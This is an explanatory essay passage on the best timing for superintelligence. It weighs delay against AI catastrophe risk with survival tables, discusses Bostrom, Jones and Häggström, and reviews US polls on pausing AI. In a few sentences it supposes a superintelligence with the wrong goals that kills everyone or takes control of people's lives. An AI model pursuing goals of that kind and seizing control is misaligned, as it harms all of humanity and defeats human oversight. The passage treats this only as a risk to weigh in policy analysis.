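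Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year removes more AI risk than it adds from other dangers, which is roughly the rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021). This is a better stopping rule than waiting until falling AI risk meets the rising risk from other dangers, as Alexander describes. Suppose that other dangers have a 0.2% chance each year of killing everyone and that superintelligence would end those dangers. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and ordinary deaths don't count, the best delay is about 22 years. That fits Alexander's conclusion, although the 0.2% figure is invented.

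These dangers matter much less once ordinary deaths are included. They raise the yearly loss due to waiting from 0.76% to 0.96% and shorten the best delay from about 11 years to nine. The effect would be smaller still if AI itself caused some of the danger. Bostrom thinks AI just short of full capability is more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly, because it could help people make biological weapons, while new medicines would still need long trials.

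### Who and what to count

These calculations assume that the benefits require better frontier AI. If existing models and specialised medical systems could prevent half of the deaths anyway, the threshold would drop to 0.38 points. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would change the result even more. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that slows age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then wait 50 years for safer AI.

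They also assume that delay makes AI safer, and nobody has measured by how much. Kokotajlo personally estimates a 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A and more than 50% in a race, which implies a fall of at least 3.5 percentage points a year over a decade, over four times the threshold. But a badly designed pause could increase the risk. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, and that a premature pause could make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A temporary pause might also become permanent if the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

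Counting future generations usually favours delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while they would lose very little from a few years' wait. Jones found an exception in which AI would double the lifespan of everyone ever born. A person who valued all generations equally might then accept a 50% risk of extinction. But this again compares using AI now with never using it. After a ten-year delay, nearly all future people would still get the longer lives.

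Harms other than death also matter. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would make haste look better if only deaths counted. But the survivors could still lose control over their own lives. Counting only deaths also leaves out the pain and disability that better medicine could relieve. Jones adds that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, even though each person's chance of dying is the same. Anyone who shares that view should accept less risk than his tables allow.

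For these reasons, Bostrom does not treat his calculation as a policy recommendation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse the paper's point of view all things considered, and calls it one possible part of a more complex view. A critic in that discussion still expects people to quote the paper in support of acceleration. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent.

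### Slowing down or halting

The next table combines ordinary deaths with the risk from AI. It assumes that 0.76% of people alive today die each year until AI arrives, that AI then prevents all ordinary deaths, and that the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year. Each figure is the share of people alive today who would, on average, still be alive after AI arrived.

| Length of delay | Starting risk 2% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 60% |
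| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 80% | 40% |
| 5 years | 95% | 85% | 62% |
| 10 years | 92% | 86% | 73% |
| 20 years | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| 30 years | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| 50 years | 68% | 68% | 68% |

The figures for long delays are too high, because the death rate would rise as today's people grew older. Even so, each additional year of delay brings less benefit because there is less risk left to remove, while people keep dying. With a starting risk of 20%, the first year removes two percentage points of risk and the twentieth removes less than 0.3. Delay is therefore worthwhile for about a decade in that case, for about twice as long if the risk starts at 60%, and not at all if it starts at 2%.

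A slowdown like Plan A would probably cause fewer deaths than the ten-year row suggests. Superintelligence would arrive ten years late, but AI as good as the best medical researchers would arrive only about five years late and could develop many of the cures. That AI could also work on safety. The slowdown would lose this advantage if expert-level AI turned out to be too dangerous to use, as Scher and colleagues fear.

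A halt at today's level would postpone nearly all of the benefits that require better AI, and safety research would probably be slower without better AI to help. If the risk from AI started at 60% and fell by only 3% a year, a 30-year halt would leave about 60% of today's people alive after AI arrived. Launching immediately would leave 40%, and a ten-year slowdown in which risk fell by 10% a year would leave 73%. Advocates of a halt would dispute the 10% rate, and if risk fell by only 3% a year during the slowdown too, it would leave only 52%.

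A permanent halt would let people live out their ordinary lives. Whether that is better than launching AI depends on what AI would bring. If AI offered 1,400 years of life, Bostrom calculates that a permanent halt would be better only if the risk of AI killing everyone exceeded 97%. If it offered 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33%. If AI brought only wealth, a permanent halt would be better in Jones's models once the risk reached a threshold of between 2% and 7%.

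### What people say they want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports almost the same result from a survey seven months earlier. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach even when the alternative was rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

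A pause is also popular. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* covers a 2025 survey about a "temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Respondents were first told that some experts had proposed this, which may have encouraged them to agree. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, covers another 2025 survey. That survey found majorities for both a slow, heavily regulated approach and an "immediate pause" until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

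| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | Adults, February 2026 | Speed of AI progress | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause until stronger regulation | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
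| Future of Life Institute | Adults, 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% for |
| Future of Life Institute | The same | Immediate pause until proven safe | 64% for |

At least 37% of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause, since support for the two adds up to 137%. Many people may see slowing and pausing as two ways of asking for more caution rather than as competing policies.

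A ban is less popular when people can choose something milder. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

All of these polls were in the United States, and people in poorer or older countries might answer differently. The questions on speed and pausing also did not mention that slowing AI might delay cures, so the answers show how worried Americans are about AI but not how many years of medical progress they would give up to make it safer.
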